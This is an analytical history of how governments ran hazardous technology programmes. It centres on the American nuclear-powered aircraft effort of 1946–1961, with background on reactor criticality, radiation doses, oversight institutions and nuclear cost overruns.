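# Governing hazardous engineering programmes: nuclear propulsion, nuclear weapons and other precedents for technologies that could cause catastrophe

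## The programmes and what made them hazardous

A hazardous engineering programme is an organised, funded effort to build a technology whose failure or use could cause mass harm. Armies ran such programmes to develop poison gas during the First World War, and from the 1940s governments took on many more, most of them nuclear and many secret at the start. The United States built the atomic bomb, put reactors into submarines, tried to put them into bombers, missiles and rockets, sent one into orbit, and stockpiled nerve agents and disease organisms. The Soviet Union did much the same. Neither country had settled law or engineering practice to draw on, so officials worked out as they went who set a machine's purpose, what it should cost, who could stop a test, how unlikely an accident had to be, and when to abandon a programme.

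The definition says "failure or use" because a reactor harms people when it fails, while a nuclear weapon harms people when it works as intended and may harm quite different people if it goes off by accident. The definition leaves out dams and chemical plants, which can kill thousands, because their operators run them as established businesses and not as projects to make something new.

### Three kinds of loss

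The mildest bad outcome is that a programme spends its money and produces nothing usable, as happened with the American nuclear-powered aircraft. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put the cost from 1946 to mid-1961 at about $1,040 million, including $201 million for facilities and equipment. GAO found that the programme had never flown an aircraft on nuclear power or built a prototype. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for the reactors, replied that the research on shielding and high-temperature materials had helped the space programme, but conceded that nobody could realistically total up the benefits. The $1,040 million is not a whole-life cost, which would cover all the spending the programme caused, including clean-up, disposal, compensation and liabilities after it ended.

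In bounded physical harm, people die or land becomes unusable, but the damage is limited by how much dangerous material there is and where it can go. That limit may be high. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, about 134 plant workers and firefighters suffered acute radiation sickness and 28 of them died, according to *High Radiation Doses*, a public guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Fallout reached much of Europe. But a reactor holds a finite stock of radioactive material, and engineers can estimate beforehand what would follow if all of it escaped. This estimate allows a government to set a safety criterion (a limit on the probability or size of an accident that a system must be shown to meet) or to offer a contractor an indemnity (a promise to cover its liability for accidents).

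Unbounded or irreversible harm comes from a process that, once started, is sustained by something outside the machine. Physicists on the wartime bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the air. An escaped pathogen can sustain itself by infecting people. In either case, the amount released at the start is a poor guide to the final toll, and there may be no second attempt in which to apply the lessons. Whether a pathogen poses this kind of risk depends on the organism. Anthrax that leaked from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, but the outbreak ended because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. Smallpox does pass between people, so a leak of it might have kept spreading.

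Most of the historical cases risked only bounded harm. The exceptions are work on contagious organisms and the first atomic test, which its designers feared for a time could cause unbounded harm. Nuclear weapons could cause either kind, since the accidental detonation of one bomb would do terrible but bounded damage, while the damage from a war started by that accident may be unbounded. The term "catastrophic downside" covers any possible loss so large or irreversible that nobody can repair it afterwards or treat it as routine. This includes all unbounded harm and the very worst bounded harm.

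### Reactors, shielding and criticality

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split. This process, called fission, releases heat, two or three neutrons, and radioactive fragments called fission products. A reactor holds fuel in an arrangement that lets these neutrons split more nuclei at a steady rate, while a coolant carries the heat away to do work. In a power station or a submarine, the heat makes steam. In a direct-cycle aircraft engine, the coolant is air. The compressor forces the air through the reactor, where the fuel heats it, and the hot air leaves through the exhaust nozzle, producing thrust.

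NRC's *Criticality* defines a reactor as critical when each fission releases enough neutrons to sustain an ongoing series of reactions. Engineers measure this with a multiplication factor, k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A starting population of N neutrons becomes N × kⁿ after n generations. If k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady, as it does in normal operation. If k is above 1, the reactor is supercritical and the neutron population grows, which NRC's *Supercriticality* describes as the way operators raise a reactor's power.

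Control is possible because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, emerge seconds or even minutes after the fission that led to them. As long as the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, the power changes slowly enough for control rods, which absorb neutrons, to regulate it. If the reaction can grow without them, the assembly is prompt critical. Power can then multiply many times in a fraction of a second, and the core may burst before any control mechanism has moved. Designers of fission bombs try to push the assembly as far past this point as they can before it blows itself apart.

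Whether a reactor goes critical depends as much on its shape and surroundings as on the quantity of fuel. Water slows neutrons and reflects them back into the core, so a reactor that is safely subcritical in air may go critical in the sea. *Literature Review* (Shockley, 2023), a survey of space nuclear safety for the NRC, describes this flaw in TOPAZ-II, a Soviet-designed space reactor that a failed launch could have dropped into the ocean.

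Fission also gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through ordinary structures. Concrete and steel absorb them, as the NRC's *Glossary of Terms* notes, but large amounts are needed. The weight of this shielding is a minor problem for a power station and a manageable one for a submarine, but it nearly ruled out putting a reactor in an aircraft. The Air Force historian Waid, in *History in Two*, compares a typical 1950s reactor to two railroad cabooses stacked one on top of the other.

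A reactor still needs shielding after it is turned off, because its fission products keep emitting radiation, some for minutes and some for centuries. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so a reactor that has never run is much less hazardous in a crash than one that has, as long as the crash does not make it critical.

### What a dose does to a person

The American unit of radiation dose is the rem, which measures the energy the body absorbs, weighted by its biological effect. One sievert equals 100 rem. A related unit, the rad, measures the absorbed energy alone. For gamma rays, the dose in rem and the dose in rad are the same number.

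American rules allow a nuclear worker to receive at most five rem of radiation a year. That dose causes no symptoms, but it may cause cancer decades later. NRC's *Instruction Concerning Risks from Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1996) estimates 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem, so five rem would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 1 in 500, from roughly 20 per cent to 20.2 per cent. The estimate extrapolates from people who received much larger doses, and the NRC accepts that the true risk at low doses could be higher, or zero. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would keep the five-rem limit but drop the further duty to hold doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

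A person who received a single dose of 25 rem would probably not notice it. A blood test might show a temporary fall in white cells, according to the dose table used by the Washington State health department, and the NRC adds that men may become temporarily sterile. Radiation sickness requires a higher dose, usually more than about 70 rad for the bone marrow form, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Using the NRC's coefficient, 25 rem adds about one percentage point to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer. This probably understates the risk from a single dose, because the NRC scaled the coefficient down to suit slow exposure.

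A dose of 500 rem received at once will probably kill anyone who goes without medical care. ORISE, a US institute that trains doctors for radiation emergencies, estimates that 350 to 400 rad (3.5 to 4 gray) would kill half of healthy young adults who went untreated. Vomiting and diarrhoea begin within hours of a 500 rem dose, and hair loss and fever follow within weeks.

These early effects depend on how quickly a person receives the dose, because the body repairs and replaces damaged cells. The NRC states that even 300 to 500 rad would not produce them if it built up gradually over weeks or months. To interpret a safety criterion expressed as a dose, a reader therefore also needs to know how quickly people would receive it.

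### The American institutions

Congress created the AEC in 1946 and widened its duties in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the way to commercial nuclear power. From then on a single agency developed and produced nuclear weapons, promoted civilian reactors, and decided whether those reactors were safe. A history of the AEC's regulatory work, hosted by the NRC, calls this a "statutory conflict of interest", which seems fair because the law itself created the conflict, even if everyone acted in good faith. The conflict lasted until 1974, when Congress gave civilian regulation to the new NRC, and weapons and the promotion of nuclear power to what is now the Department of Energy. Shockley notes that the NRC received no authority over defence nuclear facilities, including the weapons plants.

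The armed services were the customers. A service wrote the requirement, the formal statement of what a system must do and why it is needed, but did not pay for everything it asked for. On the nuclear aircraft, the AEC paid for the reactor and its shield, and the Air Force paid for the turbomachinery and airframe. The AEC spent $508 million, the Air Force $518 million and the Navy $14 million. The AEC and the Air Force each signed their own contracts with the same two engine builders, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, and GAO found that the Air Force allowed them fixed-fee rates about double the AEC's. Late in 1952 the two agencies put one Air Force officer in charge of both their aircraft reactor offices. Waid identifies him as Donald Keirn, who held both posts until he retired in 1959. This gave the programme a single manager, but it also put the customer's officer in charge of the developer's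 office.

Congress oversaw the programmes through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives had a legal duty to "make continuing studies of the activities of the Atomic Energy Commission". The trade journal Power Magazine regards the committee as a serious mistake that blurred the line between executive and legislative power. The committee's members mostly wanted to expand the programmes they oversaw. They were among the nuclear aircraft's most persistent supporters, but in 1959 the committee complained that the aircraft programme, then thirteen years old, still had no firm set of objectives.

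The GAO was the last to review the work, usually after the money had been spent. It had the legal power to inspect contractors' books and used it. Some of the weaknesses it found at General Electric and Pratt & Whitney were of a kind that the AEC's internal auditors had already reported but nobody had corrected. But the GAO examined only the programme's administration. It said that whether the programme's many changes of objective had been reasonable was outside its scope, and it did not judge whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was a sensible goal.

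None of these bodies provided independent review, meaning the examination of a safety case by people who do not answer to the programme's managers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards came closest, but this panel of outside experts, which studied reactor proposals for the AEC, could only advise. Technical authority, the power to refuse a design, test or operation on safety grounds, stayed within the organisations that wanted the machine built. In some programmes that worked well, largely because of who held the authority.

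### The cases

The aircraft's cost in the table comes from GAO, and the counts of space reactors come from Shockley. Costs are in the dollars of the time unless the entry gives a year. They indicate scale but can't be used to rank the programmes, because they cover very different things, from a single engine to an entire arsenal.

| Case and dates | Sponsor | Purpose | Approximate cost | Worst plausible accident | Outcome | Main section |
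|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | US Army | First atomic bombs | $2 billion | Ignition of the atmosphere, as feared before the first test | One test and two bombs used on Japan in 1945 | Bounding an unknown catastrophe |
| Nuclear aircraft, 1946–61 | Air Force, AEC | Bomber with almost unlimited range | $1.04 billion | Crash that breaks open a reactor near a town | Engines ran on the ground; none powered a flight | Setting a requirement |
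| Nuclear weapons, from 1947 | AEC and successors, armed services | Deterrence and war | $5.5 trillion for 1940–96 (1996 dollars) | Accidental nuclear explosion, or a war that follows one | Dozens of accidents, none with a nuclear explosion | Designing for accidents |
| Naval reactors, from 1948 | Navy, AEC and successors | Submarines and ships that rarely refuel | Continuing annual budget | Core melts in a harbour | At sea since 1955; the Navy reports no reactor accident | One technical authority |
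| Nuclear rockets (Rover/NERVA), 1955–73 | AEC, Air Force, then NASA | Missiles at first, later flights to the planets | $1.4 billion | Reactor breaks up or goes critical after a failed launch | Successful ground tests; never flew | Cancelling a programme |
| Project Pluto, 1957–64 | Air Force, AEC | Low-flying missile with a nuclear ramjet | $260 million | Unshielded reactor strays over inhabited land | Two engines ran on the ground; never flew | Cancelling a programme |
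| Project Orion, 1958–65 | Defense Department, Air Force, NASA | Spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions | $10 million | Launch failure with hundreds of bombs aboard | Flew only a small model, on chemical explosives | Cancelling a programme |
| Space reactors, from the 1950s | AEC; Soviet government | Electric power for satellites | No firm total | Reactor goes critical in a failed launch, or scatters fuel on re-entry | One US and about 38 Soviet reactors launched; two Soviet ones scattered material | Approving each use |
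| Biological weapons, 1943–69 | US Army | Disease as a weapon | $700 million | Escape of a contagious organism | President Nixon renounced them in 1969 | Cancelling a programme |
| Chemical weapons, from 1917 | US Army | Nerve and blister agents | $40 billion for destruction alone | Release upwind of a town | The US finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023 | Cancelling a programme |

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that the actor could pursue and has reason to want. Ending the biological programme is the clearest example here. Ending the aircraft programme is a doubtful example, because by 1961 the Air Force had other ways to carry out the same mission.

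Each of these cases has a public record that includes budgets, test results, accident reports and at least one decision that somebody had to defend in writing. Each also shows one means of governance more clearly than the others do. Choosing cases on these grounds introduces a bias, because programmes that remain secret are missing and audited failures are easier to study than successes that drew little attention.

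The record is also mostly American, which distorts the picture most where foreign experience was greatest. The Soviet Union flew nearly forty reactors, while the United States flew one, but the Soviet Union disclosed only a few details of its safety systems, in statements to a United Nations committee. Shockley found no sign that Soviet safety analyses ever became public.

The world survived every one of these programmes, which biases the evidence about accidents that would have left nobody to record them, such as igniting the atmosphere. Survival has little effect on the evidence about smaller accidents, because a burst reactor leaves witnesses, wreckage and usually an inquiry. Decades of submarine voyages are therefore some evidence of how safe naval reactors are, but the atmosphere not igniting in 1945 is very weak evidence of how large that risk looked, or should have looked, beforehand.

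## Setting a requirement: the nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946 to 1961

A programme sets its requirement first because most later choices follow from it. For a bomber, the requirement states how far and how fast the aircraft must fly, what it must carry and when it must enter service. Engineers use those figures to work out the thrust and the permissible weight, then use the thrust to work out how hot the reactor must run. The temperature narrows the choice of materials, and the materials determine which laboratories and test stands the programme needs. Companies are then contracted to carry out particular steps. If the requirement changes, a company may be left building a laboratory for an engine the programme no longer wants.

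The Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme worked towards eight different objectives in its last nine years. The idea appealed for the same reason throughout. A reactor uses so little fuel that a nuclear-powered bomber could, in principle, stay up for days, or fly from the middle of the United States to any target in the world and back without refuelling.

### Two ways to heat the air

An ordinary jet engine burns fuel to heat compressed air. Both American nuclear designs used a reactor instead, but they transferred its heat to the air in different ways.

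General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which air cools the reactor. The heated air turns a turbine that drives the compressor, then leaves through the nozzle. The engine has few parts because it needs no other coolant. But the reactor makes some of the argon in the air radioactive, and if a fuel element cracks or melts, its fission products go straight out with the exhaust.

Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle keeps the air out of the reactor. Liquid metal picks up heat as it flows through the core, then passes that heat to a second loop of liquid metal in a heat exchanger. Pumps send the metal in the second loop to radiators inside the jet engine, where it heats the passing air. The exhaust should stay clean, but the pumps, pipes and radiators must hold very hot liquid metal without leaking.

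The AEC compared the direct and indirect cycles in November 1959, in a summary that GAO reproduces. The direct cycle was further along, and its reactors had already run. But it needed a large surface to pass heat to the air, and therefore a large core and a heavy shield. Liquid metal carried heat far better than air, so the indirect cycle could use a smaller core and a lighter shield. However, no reactor had used the chosen coolant, the alloy that would hold it was still under development, and Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor. The AEC concluded that it could not yet choose between the cycles with confidence. By then Pratt & Whitney had already dropped two earlier reactor designs, one of which had cost about $48 million. Over the whole programme, the government spent about $563 million on the direct cycle and $280 million on the indirect cycle.

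### Shield weight, crew dose and performance

A layer of shielding lets through a fixed fraction of the radiation that reaches it. If one layer lets through a tenth, two let through a hundredth. For a simple beam, the fraction that passes through a thickness x is e^(−μx), where μ depends on the material and the kind of radiation. Each tenfold cut in the dose therefore requires the same additional thickness all the way round the reactor.

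A larger reactor core makes each of those layers heavier, which is why core size mattered so much in the choice of cycle. A shield of thickness t around a spherical core of radius r has a volume of (4/3)π[(r + t)³ − r³]. A shield one metre thick takes up about 11 cubic metres around a core 0.8 metres across, and about 18 around a core 1.3 metres across, roughly the diameter of General Electric's last test reactor.

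The crew's dose also depended on hours in the air, so the long flights that made the aircraft attractive also made shielding harder. Under the current American limit of five rem a year, a crew that flew 500 hours a year could receive no more than 0.01 rem per hour on average. Designers could lower the dose without adding weight by seating the crew as far forward as possible, because radiation weakens with distance from the reactor.

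In 1949 engineers found a larger weight saving, which they called the divided shield, by putting some of the shielding around the reactor and the rest around the crew compartment. According to *Chronological History of NEPA and GE-ANP*, a sympathetic account, this cut the aircraft's gross weight by 30 per cent, to 650,000 pounds (about 295 tonnes). But everything between the two shields was now exposed to strong radiation. The programme had to test how well tyres, oils, insulation and electronics withstood it, and mechanics could not simply walk up to an aircraft that had just landed.

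Convair, which designed the airframe, measured the radiation in flight by putting a small working reactor in a converted B-36 bomber. The aircraft, powered only by conventional engines, made 47 flights before the tests ended in March 1957.

Performance depended above all on temperature. General Electric expected one version of its engine to heat air to about 1,500°F (815°C) and give 26,000 pounds of thrust. A version running 200°F hotter would give 42,000 pounds, but it needed fuel elements made of better alloys or ceramics. The cooler reactor could fly sooner, but a good bomber needed the hotter one, and most of the programme's changes of direction came from arguments about which to pursue first.

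### The first five years

In May 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation a contract to find out whether nuclear flight was possible. Fairchild led ten other companies in this project, known as NEPA, which moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It cost about $21 million and ended in 1951 with the conclusion that nuclear flight was technically feasible.

The AEC had meanwhile asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an outside opinion. The resulting Lexington report of 1948 found a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight could succeed. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024) gives the report's forecast as at least fifteen years and $1 billion, while *Chronological History* gives it as fifteen to twenty years and $2 billion. The Lexington group also warned that guided missiles might make the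 bomber obsolete by the time it flew, and that the site of any crash would be uninhabitable. The Air Force, which had been promising a flight within five years, quoted the sentence about strong probability, and its opponents quoted the one about crashes.

The Lexington report left the government to decide whether the aircraft was worth the money. The AEC put that question to the military in December 1948 and again two years later. In March 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered by declaring a military requirement for "a nuclear power plant suitable for aircraft propulsion". This allowed the AEC to proceed, but the requirement was only for an engine and did not specify a mission, speed or range, so it gave reactor designers very little guidance.

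### Eight objectives in nine years

The table follows GAO's list of the main changes of direction. GAO treats the dates as approximate because each change took months to reach the contractors.

| Period | Objective | First nuclear flight then expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 to May 1953 | Demonstrate nuclear flight (the X-6) | Late 1956 |
| May 1953 to November 1954 | Applied research and components | No date |
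| November 1954 to December 1956 | Weapon System 125-A, a bomber with a supersonic dash | Second half of 1960 |
| January to March 1957 | Experimental development without a flight goal | No date |
| April 1957 to February 1958 | Experimental development with a flight goal | Late 1963 or 1964 |
| March to October 1958 | A militarily useful subsonic aircraft | No date |
| October 1958 to July 1959 | CAMAL, a missile carrier | No approved date |
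| July 1959 to March 1961 | High-performance reactors | Mid-1960s |

Whenever the programme had a date for its first flight, that date was between four and seven years away.

The X-6 plan was to fly a test aircraft based on the B-36. In March 1953 the Air Force's scientific advisers recommended halving the programme because the state of the technology did not justify so much activity. In April the National Security Council cancelled it as unnecessary to national security. Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense, compared the aircraft to a "shitepoke", a large marsh bird that can fly but not much more. General Electric had to stop work on a reactor for ground testing, although it had already made most of the major parts. Yet in May the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the AEC with the armed services, told Congress that the 1951 requirement for the aircraft's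 engine was still valid.

In March 1955 the Air Force at last issued a detailed requirement, for Weapon System 125-A. The bomber was to reach any target in the world from bases deep inside the United States. It would cruise at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound on nuclear power, burn chemical fuel for a supersonic dash near the target, and enter service in 1963. Detailed design showed that no available material could meet these demands. The predicted dash grew shorter and the aircraft heavier, and the government cancelled the system in December 1956. Two Air Force panels reported in 1957 that existing technology could not meet the specification. The Air Force did not formally replace the requirement until November 1960.

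The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revived the idea of flying early. The Air Force proposed putting General Electric's engine in a KC-135 tanker or a similar aircraft, with a first flight in January 1962. The Navy proposed converting a British flying boat, the Princess, and later put the cost at about $200 million. In February 1958 President Eisenhower refused to speed up the programme because he thought a quick demonstration would divert effort from the problems that had to be solved to build a useful military aircraft.

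The Air Force's Strategic Air Command next asked for CAMAL, short for Continuously Airborne Missile-Launcher and Low-Level Weapon System. The aircraft would stay in the air for long periods, fire missiles, and fly in at low altitude and subsonic speed. These demands were more realistic because they used the aircraft's endurance and dropped the supersonic dash. The Air Force adopted the requirement in October 1958, but within two months the Defense Department had refused to pay for flight tests. Convair won the design competition the following March, although the department had not approved the bomber.

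Herbert York, a physicist and the Pentagon's director of research and engineering since December 1958, ended the CAMAL work in July 1959. He told the AEC to concentrate on reactors hot enough to be useful and to put off plans for flight. The AEC's chairman replied that it would be "deplorable" to finish another advanced reactor and learn that the military had no requirement for it. He asked for firm objectives, and in September York's office supplied interim ones for an aircraft that would fly at 0.8 to 0.9 of the speed of sound at about 35,000 feet. The AEC then asked whether both companies should build engines for it, and was told in February 1960 that both should continue for now but that only one company's engine would be flown.

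In his last budget, in January 1961, Eisenhower halved the programme's funding and proposed to continue work on only one of the two engines, without saying which. In March President Kennedy stopped work on both. He told Congress that a useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect, and that even the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion.

### The ground tests in Idaho

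General Electric tested its engines at the AEC's reactor station in the Idaho desert. Crews mounted a reactor and modified J-47 jet engines on a dolly, and a shielded locomotive hauled the dolly a mile and a half along a four-rail track to the test pad. Exhaust passed through filters and up a 150-foot stack. The operators sat in an earth-covered concrete bunker.

The first machine was the Heat Transfer Reactor Experiment No. 1, or HTRE-1. Around the start of 1956, its operators started the engine on chemical fuel and slowly withdrew the control rods. As the reactor heated the air, an automatic valve shut off the fuel, and the engine ran on nuclear heat alone. Idaho National Laboratory calls this a world first. The test showed that the direct cycle worked in principle, but it showed little about whether such an engine could fly, because the engineers had not tried to limit the machine's size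 or weight. The reactor also gave off more gamma radiation than they expected, which implied a heavier shield.

For HTRE-2, machinists cut an eleven-inch hole in the middle of the same reactor so that engineers could expose new materials to radiation at up to 2,800°F. HTRE-3 was closer to an aircraft engine, with a horizontal layout and a flight-type shield. In its first trials in late 1958, a surge of power melted some of the fuel, which *Chronological History* says delayed the work by six months. A year later it ran at full power for 126 hours. By the end of 1960 it could start two jet engines without chemical fuel. Between runs, workers filled a gap around its core with mercury, a dense temporary shield that let them approach sooner. One engineer recalled that the site held three-quarters of the free world's mercury.

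These runs released radioactive material into the open air, and some deliberately blocked the airflow to imitate an accident. John Horan, who directed health and safety for the AEC's Idaho office, set the weather conditions for each run and limited General Electric to a tenth of the permitted exposure beyond the site boundary. An Air Force captain once called to say that the flag outside his window showed exactly the required wind. Horan refused the test, replying that the wind was different at 150 feet, where the stack released the exhaust. The Air Force appealed to another AEC office and lost. Horan could stop a release on technical grounds, though he had no say over whether the country needed the aircraft.

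The safety staff worried more about a crash than about emissions from the stack. In 1957 they held a used fuel element over burning jet fuel for two hours, and it survived almost intact. They heated a second element in an electric furnace, where it melted within ninety seconds. The wind then changed and carried traces of radioactive caesium back over a neighbouring facility.

The Air Force nevertheless planned to fly from the Idaho site, on a runway more than four miles long. A Defense Department study group advised against building it there in April 1957, and a second panel recommended an island or coastal base that December. The AEC ruled out all its own sites in December 1958, but did not formally tell York's office until September 1959. By then contractors had finished an $8 million hangar for the aircraft.

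### What the auditors found

GAO published its audit, *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, in 1963, two years after the cancellation. Of the $1,040 million total, $839 million went to operating costs and the rest to facilities and equipment.

The programme had spent about $17.1 million on facilities that it barely used or never used for their intended purpose. The most expensive was the Idaho hangar, followed by a $6.3 million laboratory in Connecticut for testing the radiators of the indirect cycle. The builders left that laboratory as an empty shell after the Air Force withdrew its support. A second Connecticut laboratory began its first extended run in March 1961, the month the programme ended. In Georgia, the Air Force paid for two bridges and nearly six miles of unfinished road leading to a test site that it never built. Designs for other facilities cost another $3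 million and went unused.

The contracts lagged behind the decisions. After the 1956 cancellation, General Electric and the government took seven months to agree fully in writing on the company's new work, and the next change came about eight months later. In 1958 the AEC did not know whether future reactors would need yttrium, a heat-resistant metal, so it kept its options open by paying a factory to continue refining yttrium oxide for another seven months. The owner had already offered to keep the plant on standby, which GAO calculated would have saved $517,000. A dispute over indemnity separately delayed General Electric's reactor experiments by about 18 months.

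Defence officials kept asking outsiders for advice. GAO counted at least fourteen reviews from 1955 onwards, nearly all by temporary groups. One panel visited General Electric and Oak Ridge for a day each. Five of the groups had 28 members between them, and only one person served on more than one, so each new panel started almost from scratch. About a year before the programme was cancelled, York's office set up a more permanent group, whose reports contributed to the decision.

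The government also lacked the figures it needed to judge progress. For the fiscal years 1956 to 1958, General Electric's formal monthly reports did not connect spending to particular experiments. Officials could see what the company had spent on fabricating fuel, for example, but not what it had spent on the HTRE-3 experiment. The company's internal reports did break costs down by project.

GAO's auditors had incomplete evidence because staff at the joint programme office went through certain files first and removed some papers. The AEC later said it had put the papers back, but GAO decided that a second look was not worthwhile because the programme was already over.

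### Who kept the programme alive

The aircraft industry wanted work after 1945. Jet Pioneers of America (2003) begin their history of the nuclear jet engine with J. Carlton Ward, Fairchild's president, testifying in Washington on behalf of draughtsmen who no longer had bombers to draw. The nuclear aircraft programme employed more than 7,000 contractor staff when it ended.

The money was also spread widely enough to matter locally. Rumours of cuts in 1953 alarmed business and political leaders in southeast Idaho, and Idaho senator Henry Dworshak later joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lockheed built its nuclear laboratory in Georgia, the home state of Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee for most of the 1950s.

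The Joint Committee was the programme's most persistent supporter. After the National Security Council's decision in 1953, the committee summoned defence officials, who assured it that "cancellation" was a misinterpretation. After Sputnik, Representative Melvin Price, who led its research subcommittee, appealed directly to Eisenhower for an early flight. The committee complained for years, rightly, that the programme lacked firm objectives. But the objective it pressed for was a flight date, which committed the programme to the weaker reactor.

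In April 1959 Price persuaded Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to visit General Electric's plant in Ohio. Price and Donald Keirn, the Air Force general running the programme, believed afterwards that Quarles would support a flight. Quarles died of a heart attack on 8 May. His successor felt unqualified to judge the matter and left it to York. This account comes from *Chronological History*, which draws partly on W. Henry Lambright's case study, *Shooting Down the Nuclear Plane*. It is weak evidence that Quarles would have supported a flight, because it reports what two advocates thought he had decided.

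Fear of the Soviet Union also helped the programme. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber, and printed what it said were pictures of it. Newspapers accused the administration of moving too slowly, and members of Congress demanded more money. Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for the story and did not change the programme. Earlier that year, General Electric engineers had studied a Soviet book on nuclear jet engines. They found the design realistic but saw no sign that anyone was building it.

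The Soviet Union had no such aircraft. Historians have since identified the bomber in the story as the Myasishchev M-50, a jet that burned chemical fuel and first flew in October 1959, ten months after the article. In 1961 the Soviet Union flew a Tu-95 bomber with a working reactor on board, but the reactor provided no thrust. The flights tested shielding, as the American B-36 flights had six years earlier.

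### Why it failed

GAO blamed unstable objectives, arguing that no research programme of this size and difficulty could reach its goal efficiently without some stability. The Defense Department agreed that slow decisions and frequent changes had done considerable harm. The Air Force accepted the need for stability but replied that the goal had changed because officials kept revising their estimates of what the technology could achieve.

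The record of Weapon System 125-A supports the Air Force's view. That objective lasted 25 months, longer than any other, and had high priority and a detailed requirement. If instability had been the main problem, the programme should have done best in this period. Instead the engineers ran into the limits of their materials. Stable objectives would have saved money on hangars and bridges, but they would not have produced a better fuel element by 1956. A steady research programme might have produced one sooner than a series of rushed attempts to fly, though nobody can now test that.

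General Electric's side tended to stress the lack of a military need and saw the engine as nearly ready. The company had engines that ran, and in 1959 the AEC's General Advisory Committee agreed that the technology was ready for an experimental aircraft. *Chronological History* ends with York's conclusion in November 1960 that long-range missiles, nuclear submarines, refuelling in the air and overseas bases had left the aircraft without a purpose. This explains the timing of the cancellation well, but it explains the earlier setbacks less convincingly, because the Air Force went on asking for a nuclear bomber throughout the 1950s. Even in June 1959 the Joint Chiefs saw considerable military potential in nuclear flight, although they could not define a weapon that would use it.

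York, who later criticised the arms race in his book *Race to Oblivion* (1970), was most concerned with performance. In July 1959 he wrote that the programme had spent most of $900 million on short cuts to early flight and very little on a reactor that might perform well. After thirteen years it was still at least four years from flying, with an engine that "can just barely fly". He objected that no reasonable programme could deliver a useful nuclear aircraft before about 1970, and nobody yet knew what the military would need by then, though he did not claim at that point that such an aircraft could never be useful.

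York's explanation fits the evidence best, and it also accounts for much of the other two explanations. Officials kept changing the objective partly because no version of the aircraft met the previous one. The military need declined partly because chemically fuelled bombers and missiles improved while the reactor remained too heavy and its operating temperature too low. The Navy's submarine reactor, begun at about the same time, was built for a vessel that could carry the weight of its shield.

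The Lexington group had foreseen much of this in 1948, and its outside forecast proved better than any schedule the programme later set itself. When Kennedy cancelled the programme, the plan was to fly in mid-1965, after spending at least another $1 billion. The total would have been about $2 billion, with a first flight seventeen years after the Lexington report, within the range that *Chronological History* attributes to the report.

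The AEC did not accept that the money had been wasted. It claimed that the work on materials and shielding had benefited the space programme, and it put some of the people and buildings to new use. In the year after the cancellation, it budgeted about $20 million for research on high-temperature materials and reactors, including $13.3 million for Pratt & Whitney's lithium-cooled reactor. It also assigned the empty Idaho hangar to SNAP-50, a project to develop a spacecraft reactor, which never flew either. These were real benefits, but the AEC could have paid for reactor and materials research without also paying for a bomber.

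## The full cost and who paid it

GAO's total of $1.04 billion for the nuclear aircraft left out any later clean-up, as official totals for hazardous programmes often do. First estimates are usually too low even for the work they include.

### Why first estimates are too low

Planners tend to expect their own project to go better than earlier ones did, which psychologists call optimism bias. They also have a motive to keep cost estimates low, since a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval, and the politicians who approve it have often left office by the time the costs must be paid.

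An estimate may also leave out part of the work. Engineers estimate the cost of the current design, but a regulator, a court or local residents may later insist on a different one. Other costs, such as clean-up, arise decades after the programme has ended and are often paid from a different budget, so the people who want the machine built have little reason to count them.

Managers more often blame bad luck, such as difficult ground or a late permit. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) reject that explanation in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*. Bad luck should leave some projects over budget and others under it, but 96 per cent of the nuclear projects they studied went over. Overruns should also have shrunk over the decades if estimators were learning from honest mistakes, but they did not. The first argument is slightly weakened by the fact that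 a project can cost five times its budget but can never save more than the whole of it. This would raise the average overrun, but it could hardly push nearly every project over budget.

### Correcting an estimate with past projects

Reference class forecasting adjusts a project's cost estimate using the overruns of similar past projects. The forecaster works out how far each past project exceeded its budget, then raises the new estimate by enough to have covered the overruns on a chosen share of them. The forecaster does not have to guess what might go wrong, because the past projects' final costs reflect everything that went wrong, foreseen or not.

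Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who did much to spread the method, ranks nuclear power plants among the worst performers in his data. In his book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces in part, he puts their average cost overrun at 120 per cent after inflation. A few disastrous projects pull that average up. For 128 pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, his firm reported a mean overrun of 95 per cent and a median of 47 per cent to Britain's National Infrastructure Commission. Of those reactors, 97 per cent went over budget.

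The 2018 study applied the method to Switzerland's planned underground stores for nuclear waste, estimated at a base cost of 8.23 billion Swiss francs. Its reference class consisted of 194 nuclear power plants and 22 waste stores. Half of these projects had overrun by more than 67 per cent, so a budget with an even chance of being enough would be 8.23 × 1.67, or about 13.7 billion francs. A fifth had overrun by more than 202 per cent, so a government that would accept only a one-in-five chance of going over should set aside 8.23 × 3.02, or about 24.9 billion.

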